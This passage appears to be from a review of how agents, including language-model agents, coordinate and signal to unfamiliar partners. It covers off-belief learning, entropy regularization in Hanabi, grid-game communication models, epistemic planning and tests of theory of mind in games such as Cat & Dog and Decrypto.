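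This calculation treats only past actions as random. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random from now on, she would see no benefit in showing him the animal. He would earn an average of 0.17 points by picking randomly among his three options, whatever he knew, so she would quit rather than give up 5 points to remove the wall. Agents trained on that assumption, in an older method called a cognitive hierarchy, did quit.

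Off-belief learning with a random reference policy gives up the most natural implicit signals along with the arbitrary codes, whereas other-play can keep the natural ones. In the kitchen, a random cook picks up tomatoes equally often whatever the order is, so a colleague trained this way would learn nothing from seeing the informed cook carry tomatoes to the pot. It would still understand the button that displays the order.

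Repeating the procedure brings such signals back. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its reference, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level 1 cook with an order for tomato soup has good reason to fetch tomatoes, so a level 2 colleague who sees the tomatoes can infer the order, much as a literal reader would. In Cat & Dog, repetition shouldn't create a code, because the level 1 Alice is equally unlikely to use the light for either animal. But Hu and colleagues found that higher levels began to differ between runs. The agents had rarely seen the light on during training, and small errors in how they interpreted it grew from level to level.

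The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper. The last column shows the agents' scores when paired with a program that imitates human players. The self-play agents used different neural networks, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Training method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
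| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 points without any conventions. Higher-level agents score about 3 points more by inferring more from each other's moves, and they still correctly interpret the moves of partners from other training runs. However, even level 4 agents score more than 7 points lower when they play with the agent that imitates human players.

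Off-belief learning guarantees a single policy only in games where players take turns. If two agents have to press the same one of two buttons at the same moment, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning can settle on either button, as self-play can. Designers can avoid this by treating simultaneous moves as sequential, but the order they choose may affect the policy. This would be an issue for two cooks who move at the same time.

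### Keeping actions random during training

A much simpler remedy has since outperformed both methods in Hanabi. Reinforcement learning programs often give agents a small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of their choices, so that they keep trying new things. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that a much larger bonus can stop arbitrary codes from forming.

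The cut-down version of Cat & Dog shows why. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, Alice loses about $\alpha d^2/2$ of it as her use of the light becomes less random, and Bob loses about $\alpha e^2/2$. When both habits are weak and equally strong, their combined effect on the total is

$$10d^2 - \alpha d^2 = (10 - \alpha)\,d^2$$

A slight habit develops into a code when $\alpha$ is below 10, because the extra points it earns outweigh the lost bonus. Above 10, the lost bonus is larger and the habit disappears.

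Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetrical options alike without anyone having to list the symmetries. The proof assumes the agents follow the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues also covered the noisy steps of real training in an earlier version of the paper, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

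Because the trained policies are very random, the agents switch to always taking their most probable action after training. In a version of Cat & Dog where removing the wall subtracts 3 points and Bob gets 1 for declining, this produced the best policy available to strangers when $\alpha$ was 8.1 or more. Alice removed the wall and the pair earned 7 points.

The method failed when removing the wall carried an 8-point penalty. Strangers could still have earned 2 points by removing it, but Alice learned to quit for 1. With $\alpha = 8$, a Bob who sees the animal names it correctly only about 71% of the time during training, and otherwise mostly declines. Showing him the animal is therefore worth 6.8 points on average, which is enough to justify a 3-point penalty but not an 8-point one. As a result, Alice never learns to rely on the careful Bob who would appear after training.

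In Hanabi, changing the weight of the bonus had a large effect. In this table, the low weight is 0.01 and the high weight is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Low weight, own partners | Low weight, other runs | High weight, own partners | High weight, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
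| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best cross-play score with two players was 24.30, from versions of off-belief learning. A different neural network raised the five-player score to 23.59. Agents without memory needed a much larger bonus before they could understand each other, perhaps because an agent that sees only the latest move needs a more specialized code to infer much from it.

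In Yokai, a higher entropy bonus closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only when it was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Yokai may require more precise coordination than agents can develop while acting so randomly.

### Conventions that strangers can share

The high-entropy agents in two-player Hanabi score about 3.5 points more than level 1 agents, which use no conventions. They must be inferring more from each other's moves than the literal content of the hints, and doing so in much the same way in every run. So separately trained agents can learn the same code if something about the game or the training leads them all to it.

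In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much Hanabi players depend on conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance of a mistake based only on the literal hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often players actually made mistakes. Agents at level 1 of off-belief learning made mistakes 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. The difference was 21.7 points at level 5 and 26.2 for people on an online Hanabi site. Part of these differences may come from partners tending to hint at playable cards, which requires no special code.

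People relied on conventions more than the agents did, but averaged 18.5 points, compared with 24.2 for the level 5 agents. The gap in reliance was largest for a kind of message that none of the agents had learned, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another. After colour hints of this kind, people made mistakes 61 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, compared with 14 for level 5.

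Fukushima and Puphal also stopped agents from playing cards in situations where they relied heavily on conventions. Blocking play in one situation did little harm, because the agents partly made up for it in others. Blocking it in several at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses (0.77 points). Removing one code from a trained team may therefore reveal little about how much the team depends on codes overall.

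The people in these games belong to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players, so two members can share a code without having played together.

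## Showing, telling or doing the task alone

Most people who work together already share a language, which is a much larger set of conventions than those Hanabi players have to learn from their community. An informed partner who can speak may show the goal through task actions, say what it is, or finish the task alone. Words are often clearer than movements, as in the crosswalk videos, but talking takes time, and a short message may fit several goals.

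### Comparing the costs

Suppose that reaching the goal earns $V$. The informed partner could do the task alone at a cost of $a$, counted in steps, time or effort. The uninformed partner could do it for $b$, but would waste $w$ by going for the wrong goal. If a signal costs $k$ to send and the uninformed partner understands it with probability $r$, signalling is worth

$$r(V - b) - (1 - r)w - k$$

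while doing the task alone is worth $V - a$. Signalling is therefore better when

$$r > \frac{V - a + w + k}{V - b + w}$$

The cost $k$ is whatever the pair gives up to send the signal, such as the extra steps in a detour, the seconds spent talking, or the 5 points Alice loses by showing Bob the animal in Cat & Dog.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between showing and telling. Let showing cost $k_s$ and succeed with probability $r_s$, and let telling cost $k_t$ and succeed with probability $r_t$. Showing is better when

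$$(r_s - r_t)(V - b + w) > k_s - k_t$$

Telling a partner the goal usually takes less effort than making a detour to show it, so showing is worthwhile only if the action is clearer than words or is a step the task needs anyway.

### How a wall can make a word clear

How well a listener understands a word can depend on the surroundings. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, studied this with a game on a grid. Two partners try to reach a target item, but only one, the informed partner, knows which item it is. The pair earn 8 points for reaching it and lose 1 point for every step either partner takes. The informed partner goes first and can walk to an item, quit for 0 points, or send a message that names one colour or one shape. Sending a message loses no points, and the uninformed partner then has one turn to pick an item. If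 it is the wrong one, the pair earn nothing and still lose the points for their steps.

Suppose the grid holds four items and the target is the red circle. A wall stands beside one partner, who has to walk around it to reach the red square. The wall's position does not affect the other distances.

| Item | Steps for informed partner | Steps for uninformed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (target) | 7 | 2 |
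| Green circle | 7 | 2 |
| Green square | 8 | 3 |
| Red square, wall beside informed partner | 7 | 2 |
| Red square, wall beside uninformed partner | 3 | 6 |

Every word fits two items, so the listener can't tell from the word alone which one is meant. With the wall beside the informed partner, "red" could mean the circle or the square. A listener who picks one at random earns the pair 6 points half the time and loses them 2 otherwise, for an average of 2. If the informed partner walked to the circle alone, the pair would earn 8 − 7 = 1, so saying "red" is slightly better.

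If the wall is beside the uninformed partner instead, an informed partner who wanted the red square would walk 3 steps to it rather than ask the other to walk 6. "Red" must therefore mean the circle, and the pair earn 6 points. A listener who considers only the words would still go to the square half the time. Because that mistake now wastes 6 steps, "red" would be worth 0 points on average.

| Informed partner's choice | Wall beside informed partner | Wall beside uninformed partner |
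|---|---|---|
| Walk to the target | 1 | 1 |
| Say "red" to a listener who considers only the words | 2 | 0 |
| Say "red" to a listener who also considers who would walk | 2 | 6 |

The informed partner can't take a few steps as a hint in the original game, but the formula gives the value of doing so. With the wall beside the informed partner, taking two steps towards the target and stopping would beat the ambiguous word only if the listener understood the hint more than 75% of the time. If the wall is on the other side, the hint is never worthwhile, because the free word is already clear.

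### The Imagined We

Stacy and colleagues call their model of this reasoning the *Imagined We*. Each partner separately imagines a single planner, "we", that knows only what both partners know and works out how they should act together. The planner resembles the coordinator in an assistance game, except that the partners don't agree on a plan in advance. A message helps to make their two versions of the planner match.

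When the uninformed partner hears a message $m$, the imagined planner updates its belief about the goal $g$ by Bayes' rule. In the simplest version, it only rules out the goals that the message doesn't fit. The new belief, $P(g \mid m)$, then determines which joint actions $a$ the pair are likely to take:

$$P(a \mid m) = \sum_g P(a \mid g)\, P(g \mid m)$$

The probabilities $P(a \mid g)$ come from joint planning, which assigns each item to the partner who can reach it more cheaply. The informed partner knows the true goal $g^*$ and values a message by what the pair would then do:

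$$U(m, g^*) = \sum_a P(a \mid m)\, U(a, g^*)$$

It compares this with the value of walking or quitting, and usually picks the best option.

Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We with two simpler models. One interpreted messages by considering what else the speaker could have said, but ignored which partner could reach each item more easily. The other considered who should walk, but ignored the alternative words. The researchers ran 2,000 trials with each model and analysed those in which sending a message was the best choice. With nine items on the grid, the Imagined We earned 71.5% of the points that perfectly informed partners would have earned. The words-only model earned 3.7%, because its informed partner expected misunderstandings and stopped sending messages. The model that considered only who should walk earned 19.4%. Its informed partner kept sending messages, but the listener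 often misread them.

Further rounds of reasoning about the partner can make more words clear. In the layout with the wall beside the uninformed partner, "circle" would come to mean the green circle, since "red" would have been a clearer way to ask for the red one. Extra rounds helped both the Imagined We and the words-only model, but considering who would walk helped more. With six items, the simplest Imagined We pair earned 78% of the maximum when the wall was near the uninformed partner and 64% when it was near the informed partner. The words-only pair with the most rounds of reasoning earned 50% and 45% in the same two layouts. Both models did worst when the informed partner reasoned deeply and the uninformed partner didn't.

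Each simpler model lacks half of what the full model uses, so its poor scores are not surprising. The simulations show that the two kinds of reasoning work well together in this game, but people may not reason this way.

### What people do in the grid game

Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested people in the informed role in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*. They analysed the choices of 21 students, who earned 40 cents for reaching the target and lost 5 cents per step. The students could walk or send one word to a partner that was really a program. In the simpler layouts, a wall near the partner made one word clear, as in the example with the red circle. Students chose that word in 91% of trials when the wall was near the partner and 77% when it was near themselves. They also decided faster when it was near the partner, taking 4.9 seconds compared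 with 7.0.

A words-only model predicted the opposite, never choosing the clear word when the wall was near the partner, for the same reason that "red" falls to 0 in the table. But the students already preferred that word when the wall gave them no reason to choose it, so something else must also have favoured it. In harder layouts, where the students had to reason about both the wall and alternative words, moving the wall did not significantly affect their choice.

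Listeners disagree more. In *Solving Signaling Ambiguity Through Cooperation*, Stacy, Yun and colleagues gave 51 students the uninformed role and made reasoning about word choice conflict with reasoning about who would walk. For example, the items might be a green square, a green triangle and another triangle, and the message "green". A listener who considers the alternative words will choose the green triangle, because "square" would have identified the green square more clearly. But if the green triangle is nearer the informed partner, a listener who considers who would walk will choose the green square, because the partner could have walked to the triangle instead of sending a message.

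The students as a group had no significant preference, but 39 of the 51 each consistently favoured one interpretation. Those who considered who would walk decided slightly faster, and their interpretation became more common in a follow-up that corrected for a possible bias. An informed partner therefore can't be sure how a stranger will interpret "green", even though both speak the same language and want the same result.

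### When a task action passes on the knowledge

In the grid game, sending a message and walking are separate choices, but a single action can sometimes both communicate and advance the task. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) study this in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* using *epistemic planning*, which plans for changes in what people know as well as changes in the world.

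In one example, Anne is going on holiday and wants to lend Bob her apartment. She could leave the key under the doormat. This plan would work if Bob looked there, but he has no reason to. Anne has to consider Bob's perspective and add a phone call to tell him where the key is. She doesn't need to tell him to pick it up and open the door, because he can work that out himself once he knows.

Engesser and colleagues turn this into a condition on the whole plan. Let $\gamma$ be the goal, let $K_i$ mean "agent $i$ knows that", and let $((a))$ mean "action $a$ is possible and leads to a situation where". If agents 1 and 2 take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in turn, the plan must satisfy

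$$K_1((a_1))\,K_2((a_2))\,\gamma$$

In words, agent 1 must know that after the first action, agent 2 will know that the second action will achieve the goal. Each additional step in a plan adds another $K$. Leaving the key without calling fails this test, because Bob wouldn't know that looking under the mat would get him the key.

In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 know that the letter is for one of them, but not which. The name is on the envelope, where only the person receiving it can read it. The plan has two steps:

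1. Agent 1 hands the letter to agent 2, who reads the name.
2. Agent 2 hands it to agent 3.

At first, only agent 1 can tell that this plan will work. The first handover moves the letter closer to its destination and also shows agent 2 who the addressee is, so agent 2 can choose the second step without a separate message. Agent 2 can even plan in advance to keep the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and to pass it on otherwise.

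Engesser and colleagues also wrote a program that finds such plans in random networks of people. When the envelope named the addressee, the letter could take the shortest route, which averaged 1.4 handovers in networks of 10 people. In another version, each holder could check only whether the letter was for them, so the plan had to allow for passing it to everyone. A route through all 10 people averaged 10.4 handovers. The second set of networks also had fewer connections, so the missing name may not explain the whole difference.

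This kind of planning covers only some implicit signals. It requires each person to know that their step will work, so it can't use a signal that only makes one goal seem more likely. People also learn only what an action lets them observe, not what they could infer from someone's choice of action, so a colleague would learn nothing about the order from a cook's early trip to the tomatoes. And because everyone plans separately, they may choose incompatible plans, then make new ones that also conflict.

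### Language models with free messages

Language-model agents can usually send each other messages in ordinary words. If messages are unlimited and carry no penalty, the best policy may be to share everything. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave each of two agents part of the solution to a puzzle. One agent, Alice, knew only the order of five shapes, and the other, Bob, knew only the colour of each shape. They could exchange messages for up to ten turns.

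GPT-5 and Claude 4.0, two of the strongest models of 2025, solved all 30 puzzles. Their agents usually sent each other everything they knew and finished in two turns. They were just as successful with 20 shapes. Without feedback on their progress, GPT-4o pairs solved 43% of the five-shape puzzles, and pairs using GPT-3.5 or a small Llama model solved none. A single GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agent solved every five-shape puzzle when it had all the information, so the pairs failed because they communicated poorly, not because the puzzles were too hard.

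Some agents apparently assumed that their partner could see their actions as well as their messages. Cadet and colleagues added a warning to the instructions, but some confusion remained. In one game, GPT-4o as Alice asked Bob to confirm an arrangement that Bob couldn't see. Extra feedback could also cause confusion. Claude 3.5 solved 83% of puzzles when the agents knew only whether each side was finished, but 37% when they also learned which positions were wrong on both sides, which meant that each agent received corrections to a board it couldn't see.

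### When a message uses up a turn

A message is more like a task action if sending it delays the work. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two agents sorted four to six objects into bins. Each agent knew only some of the rules for where objects belonged and could reach only part of the table. On each turn, an agent could move an object, send a message or pass. The researchers trained separate versions of small language models that could ask for rules, share them, do both or do neither.

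The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 in 300 new games. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before each move. The last column shows results with an added program that rejected proposed moves that broke the game's rules, conflicted with what the agent knew or repeated earlier information.

| Messages allowed | Written reasoning | Success | Success with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | Yes | 59% | 89% |
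| Ask, and tell only when asked | Yes | 57% | 83% |
| Tell only | Yes | 37% | 65% |
| None | Yes | 38% | 54% |
| Ask and tell | No | 27% | 53% |
| None | No | 85% | 94% |

Asking was more useful than volunteering information. An agent that volunteers a rule has to guess what its partner needs to know, but a question makes that clear. With written reasoning and no checking, 79% of the rules that agents shared were redundant when they could only tell, compared with 60% when they could also ask.

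Agents that couldn't communicate and didn't write out their reasoning had the highest success rate. They kept trying placements until they found ones that worked. This result depended on the model, since a Qwen model trained the same way succeeded in only 35% of silent games. It also depended on the game, which let agents recover from wrong placements. Trial and error is an alternative to communication when mistakes waste only a turn, but it would work badly when they can't be undone, such as when a cook puts mushrooms in a soup that shouldn't have them.

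Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play with the Llama agents. Pairs succeeded in 92% of games when the agent could ask and tell, and 91% when it was silent. Games took about 19 steps in both conditions. But the silent agent made 3.6 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.9 for the agent that could communicate, and people found it more confusing. They sent it about three messages per game even though it never answered. Many also interpreted its moves as implicit communication, although it had not been trained to use moves that way.

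### Messages that a partner can act on

Even a complete message may leave the listener to work out what to do. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents in Minecraft state the division of work directly. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and agent B sees which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, or the finished table if A does. A's message lists what A will do and what B should do next, in a compact code that both know. Once their plans fit together, a program turns them into actions and checks that each agent carries out its part.

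Zhu and colleagues compared this code with ordinary dialogue, using a small language model trained for each. The agents completed all 128 test tasks either way, but their median time to agree on a plan was 2.3 seconds with the code and 7.1 seconds with dialogue. The whole task took about 25 seconds with the code and 30 with dialogue. Writing the same information in a longer structured format took nearly as long as dialogue, so most of the time saved came from shorter messages. The larger DeepSeek model completed nearly all tasks with either method, and the code cut its average time to agreement from 6.2 to 4.3 seconds.

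Agents could avoid further discussion by agreeing on several steps at once. On unfamiliar kinds of task, this raised the success rate from 91.3% to 98.1% and reduced the average number of decisions from 2.9 to 2.0. Zhu and colleagues tested only unchanging worlds with reliable messages, so they didn't measure how much time a long agreement would waste if the situation changed halfway through.

With an explicit channel, the partner doesn't have to recognize a task action as a signal, and the sender can convey information that no useful action would reveal. The sender still has to judge what the partner already knows and how the partner will interpret the words. The partners can also agree on the wrong plan. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave DeepSeek agents incorrect replies about who should do the crafting. The agents carried out all 403 agreements they then reached, but none of the 480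 attempts completed the original task as assigned.

The same problem arose without deliberate errors when agents had to choose assignments from written descriptions. Of 2,198 failures after the agents had agreed on a plan, 2,181 came from carrying out the wrong assignment exactly as agreed, and only 17 from mistakes in execution.

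## Language-model agents and the question of theory of mind

Two language models can cooperate well without either understanding what the other knows or wants. Suppose a cook fetches mushrooms if there is an onion on the middle counter and tomatoes otherwise. If a colleague leaves an onion there only for mushroom soup, the cook fetches the right ingredients every time without considering what the colleague wants. The Hanabi agents that average 24 points with their own partners and less than 3 with strangers may work similarly.

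Doing well with unfamiliar partners doesn't prove that an agent has theory of mind either. In Cat & Dog, an Alice that always removes the wall earns 5 points with any Bob that names the animal it sees, and Alice's behaviour can be written in one line of code.

Cooperative games can test at least three abilities that people group under theory of mind: inferring a partner's goal, tracking what the partner knows, and predicting how the partner will interpret one's own actions. A program may have one of these abilities and lack the others. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, uses the term for a network that observes a partner and estimates the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. The games below differ in what they require of players who have never met.

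| Game | What a player has to work out about the others |
|---|---|
| Kitchen with only one recipe | What the partner will do next |
| Kitchen where one cook sees the order | Which soup the informed cook's actions point to |
| Cat & Dog | How a stranger will interpret the light |
| Hanabi | What the partner knows, why they gave a hint, and how they will interpret one |
| Decrypto, a word game with an eavesdropper | What each listener knows, and how each will interpret a hint |

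### High scores without a model of the partner

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on several cooperative games. One was an older version of the kitchen game, in which every order is for onion soup and both cooks can see everything. GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained specifically for the game in three of five kitchens. This result is weak evidence about theory of mind, since neither cook has a goal to hide or reveal.

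In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points, GPT-4o 8.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo 1.3, compared with about 24 for trained agents. Agashe and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the theory of mind that Hanabi requires. They also asked models 198 multiple-choice questions about situations in the games. Across four models, Hanabi scores correlated at 0.85 with scores on questions about the partner's intentions and needs, but at 0.95 with scores on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Four models are too few to establish much, but a general failure to follow the game would explain the results at least as well as weak theory of mind.

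Decrypto gives a clearer example of success without theory of mind. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it from a board game. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each. For 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both hear the hints and try to work out the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they last eight turns. Everyone learns the code after each turn, so Eve gradually collects hints for each keyword.

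Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two simple programs that estimate how similar words are based on the contexts in which people use them. As Alice, each program picks hints from the 16 words most similar to a keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the most similar keyword. Neither program models what the other player knows, yet pairs of these programs averaged 5.2 to 5.6 turns against an Eve played by Llama 3.1 70B, while pairs of language models averaged 3.8 to 4.4.

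The programs did so well because they rank words in similar ways. When Lupu and colleagues gave them hints recorded from human players, they lost all ten games through misunderstandings. Language models also did worse than people at interpreting these hints:

| Player interpreting human hints | Codes misread in ten games | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 11 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% |
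| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% |
| Either word-similarity program | 20 | 0% |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human Alice could adjust her hints in response to her human partner's earlier guesses but not to a model's mistakes. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Signalling to a stranger

Hayler and colleagues tested newer models on games small enough to show why a pair failed. Their main set had nine games. In some, such as Cat & Dog, one player knows something the other needs. Others have no hidden goal. In one of these, two players meet at a narrow tunnel and one has to let the other through.

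The researchers tested language models in two forms. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then chooses its next action. A *code agent* reads the rules and writes a program that specifies what both players should do in every situation. The researchers told both kinds of agent that they would be paired with independently developed partners and should aim to score well with them.

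Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to signal "cat", but GPT-5.2, as Bob, interpreted it as "dog". In its written reasoning, Gemini had first acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and had considered removing the wall, which was the safe choice. It then decided that turning the light on would usually stand for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 did not consider declining to guess.

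Hayler and colleagues asked each model for Alice's move 100 times in the same situation to see how often it took the safe option. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed it, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the light. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information, and even a partner that understood the intended code could do no better than chance.

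Models also behaved differently when the wording changed but the rules and points stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also quit more often as Alice, and even more often when the researchers translated the game into German. If a model had worked out its move from the points and what Bob could know, these changes should have made no difference.

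### Playing with a copy

Hayler and colleagues tested whether a model would signal more if it knew that its partner was a copy of itself, since the two might find the same code natural. They added a sentence to the instructions saying that an identical instance of the model would play the other role. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from 75% to about 5%. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, the share in which they removed the wall fell from over 95% to about half.

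GPT-5.2 now turned the light on for both animals, so its copy could not tell them apart. Relying on the light more was not necessarily a mistake, since Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself in the original version of the game by consistently using "on" for cat.

One possible explanation is that a text agent sees only one animal at a time. It can decide that "on" naturally means cat when it sees a cat, and just as easily decide that it means dog in a separate game with a dog. To send a useful signal, it has to consider what it would have done with the other animal, just as the coordinator in an assistance game chooses an action for every possible goal.

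Results from the code agents fit this explanation. A program for Alice has to cover both animals, and those GPT-5.2 wrote worked well even when paired with other programs it had written separately. The table gives average scores in Cat & Dog, where removing the wall would guarantee 5 points.

| Model that wrote the program | Both roles from one program | Another program by the same model | A program by a different model |
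|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The researchers tested only three pairs of programs for each model in the third column, so those averages are rough. But the drop in the last column affects every model. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first item in a list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". A rule based on alphabetical order could also fail if the partners read the rules in different languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

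### Newer models and longer reasoning

Hayler and colleagues also asked three newer models for Alice's move, varying how much each reasoned before answering. The table shows how often the models removed the wall. In all other cases they used the light.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

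More reasoning helped all three, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and more reasoning lowered the average score of GPT-5 mini, an earlier small model, from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made GPT-5 mini more likely to assume a shared code that did not exist.

The researchers also paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with one another. Pairings of different models scored 2.9 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, unlike Gemini 3 Pro, which had relied on the light. Each pairing played only five games, so the average is imprecise, but general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will choose the safe option.

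### Signals that models do understand

Language models do much better when something in the game connects a signal with its meaning. In Hint-Guess, each player holds several cards with two features, such as a shape and a number. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and has to indicate it by showing one of their own. Sometimes the best hint has no feature in common with the target. The partner then has to reason pragmatically that, for any other target, the first player would naturally have shown a card more similar to it.

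Hayler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast as text agents, pairing each with the others. All four gave the hint a person would give in every game of the three simpler types. In the hardest type, which combined similarity with elimination, they did so 94% of the time, and their partners found the target 92% of the time. Code agents did poorly because their programs relied on sorting the cards or on the cards' positions.

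In another game, Alice can see whether Bob's lever will release a tiger or a trampoline. If she jumps, Bob can infer that it is a trampoline and pull the lever, because jumping would make no sense otherwise. Common reinforcement-learning methods usually settle on a solution where Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, since neither gains by changing alone. Code agents from several models found the better solution by reasoning about both players together.

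These successes are evidence that models can reason about how a partner will interpret an action, at least in familiar patterns, but the models could also be imitating the many examples of hinting in human writing. Either way, the successes make it hard to attribute the failures in Cat & Dog to a complete inability to consider the partner's view.

Shared associations can also mislead models. In a small card game called Tiny Hanabi, code agents tended to pair card 1 with action A and card 2 with action C. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 in a version where this pairing was as good as its opposite, but 6.5 in the original version, where only the opposite pairing could earn full points.

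### Written principles for unfamiliar partners

To help models avoid arbitrary codes, Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of general principles, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*, that separate developers could all give to their agents. An agent following these principles should check whether its plan relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on roles that the players could swap. If so, the agent should choose a different plan.

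In Cat & Dog, the principles raised the average score of Grok 4.1 Fast playing with itself from −0.75 to 5. Every pairing of the four models in the later test scored exactly 5. When the researchers instead gave the models examples of good coordination in other games, the average score for pairs of different models rose from 2.9 to 4.8, but some pairings still lost points.

The principles can also stop partners from developing a useful code. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, players can reveal the answer in early rounds and use what they learn to agree on a signal. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both averaged 50 because they kept giving up points to reveal the answer. Hayler and colleagues counted a game as a failure only if the pair scored 49.5 or less, so the failure rate fell to zero even though scores dropped.

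An automated search produced a shorter principle: prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the wording, and Grok 4.1 Fast tested them by writing programs for two of the games. The shorter principle improved Grok's scores as a text agent more than the handwritten principles did. Neither helped text agents in a small version of Hanabi, where many failures occurred because one player assumed that every hinted card was safe to play when the other had not meant this.

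Hayler and colleagues caution that their experiments do not distinguish weak theory of mind from a failure to notice that the players share no code. An Alice that wrongly assumes a shared code might predict Bob's response correctly if they did share one. The principles help, which suggests that failing to check this assumption is part of the problem. But they also steer Alice away from the light, so a model could follow them without reasoning about Bob at all.

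### Asking models what another player knows

Researchers can test theory of mind more directly by asking a model about another player's beliefs during a game. Lupu and colleagues did this in Decrypto, adapting an experiment in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and is then asked what another child would expect to find. A model playing Eve first guessed the four keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers revealed the keywords and asked the model what it had believed before the reveal, or what a second eavesdropper would believe.

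Most models recognized that someone without the answer would probably not know the exact keywords, but they predicted their own original guess no more than 10% of the time. This stricter test is hard to interpret because the models couldn't see their earlier answers. A child remembers expecting sweets, whereas the models had to reconstruct their guesses, so their failure may have more to do with consistency than with theory of mind.

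Another test, in which models chose hints as Alice and then predicted Eve's guess, gives stronger evidence of a problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, although Eve succeeded only about 52% of the time. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only guess at random among 24 codes. Reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. They seem to have attributed their own knowledge to Eve. They also failed to act on their predictions, since an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should give different hints. The older Llama 3.1 70B avoided the error on the first turn but was less accurate at predicting Eve's guesses overall.

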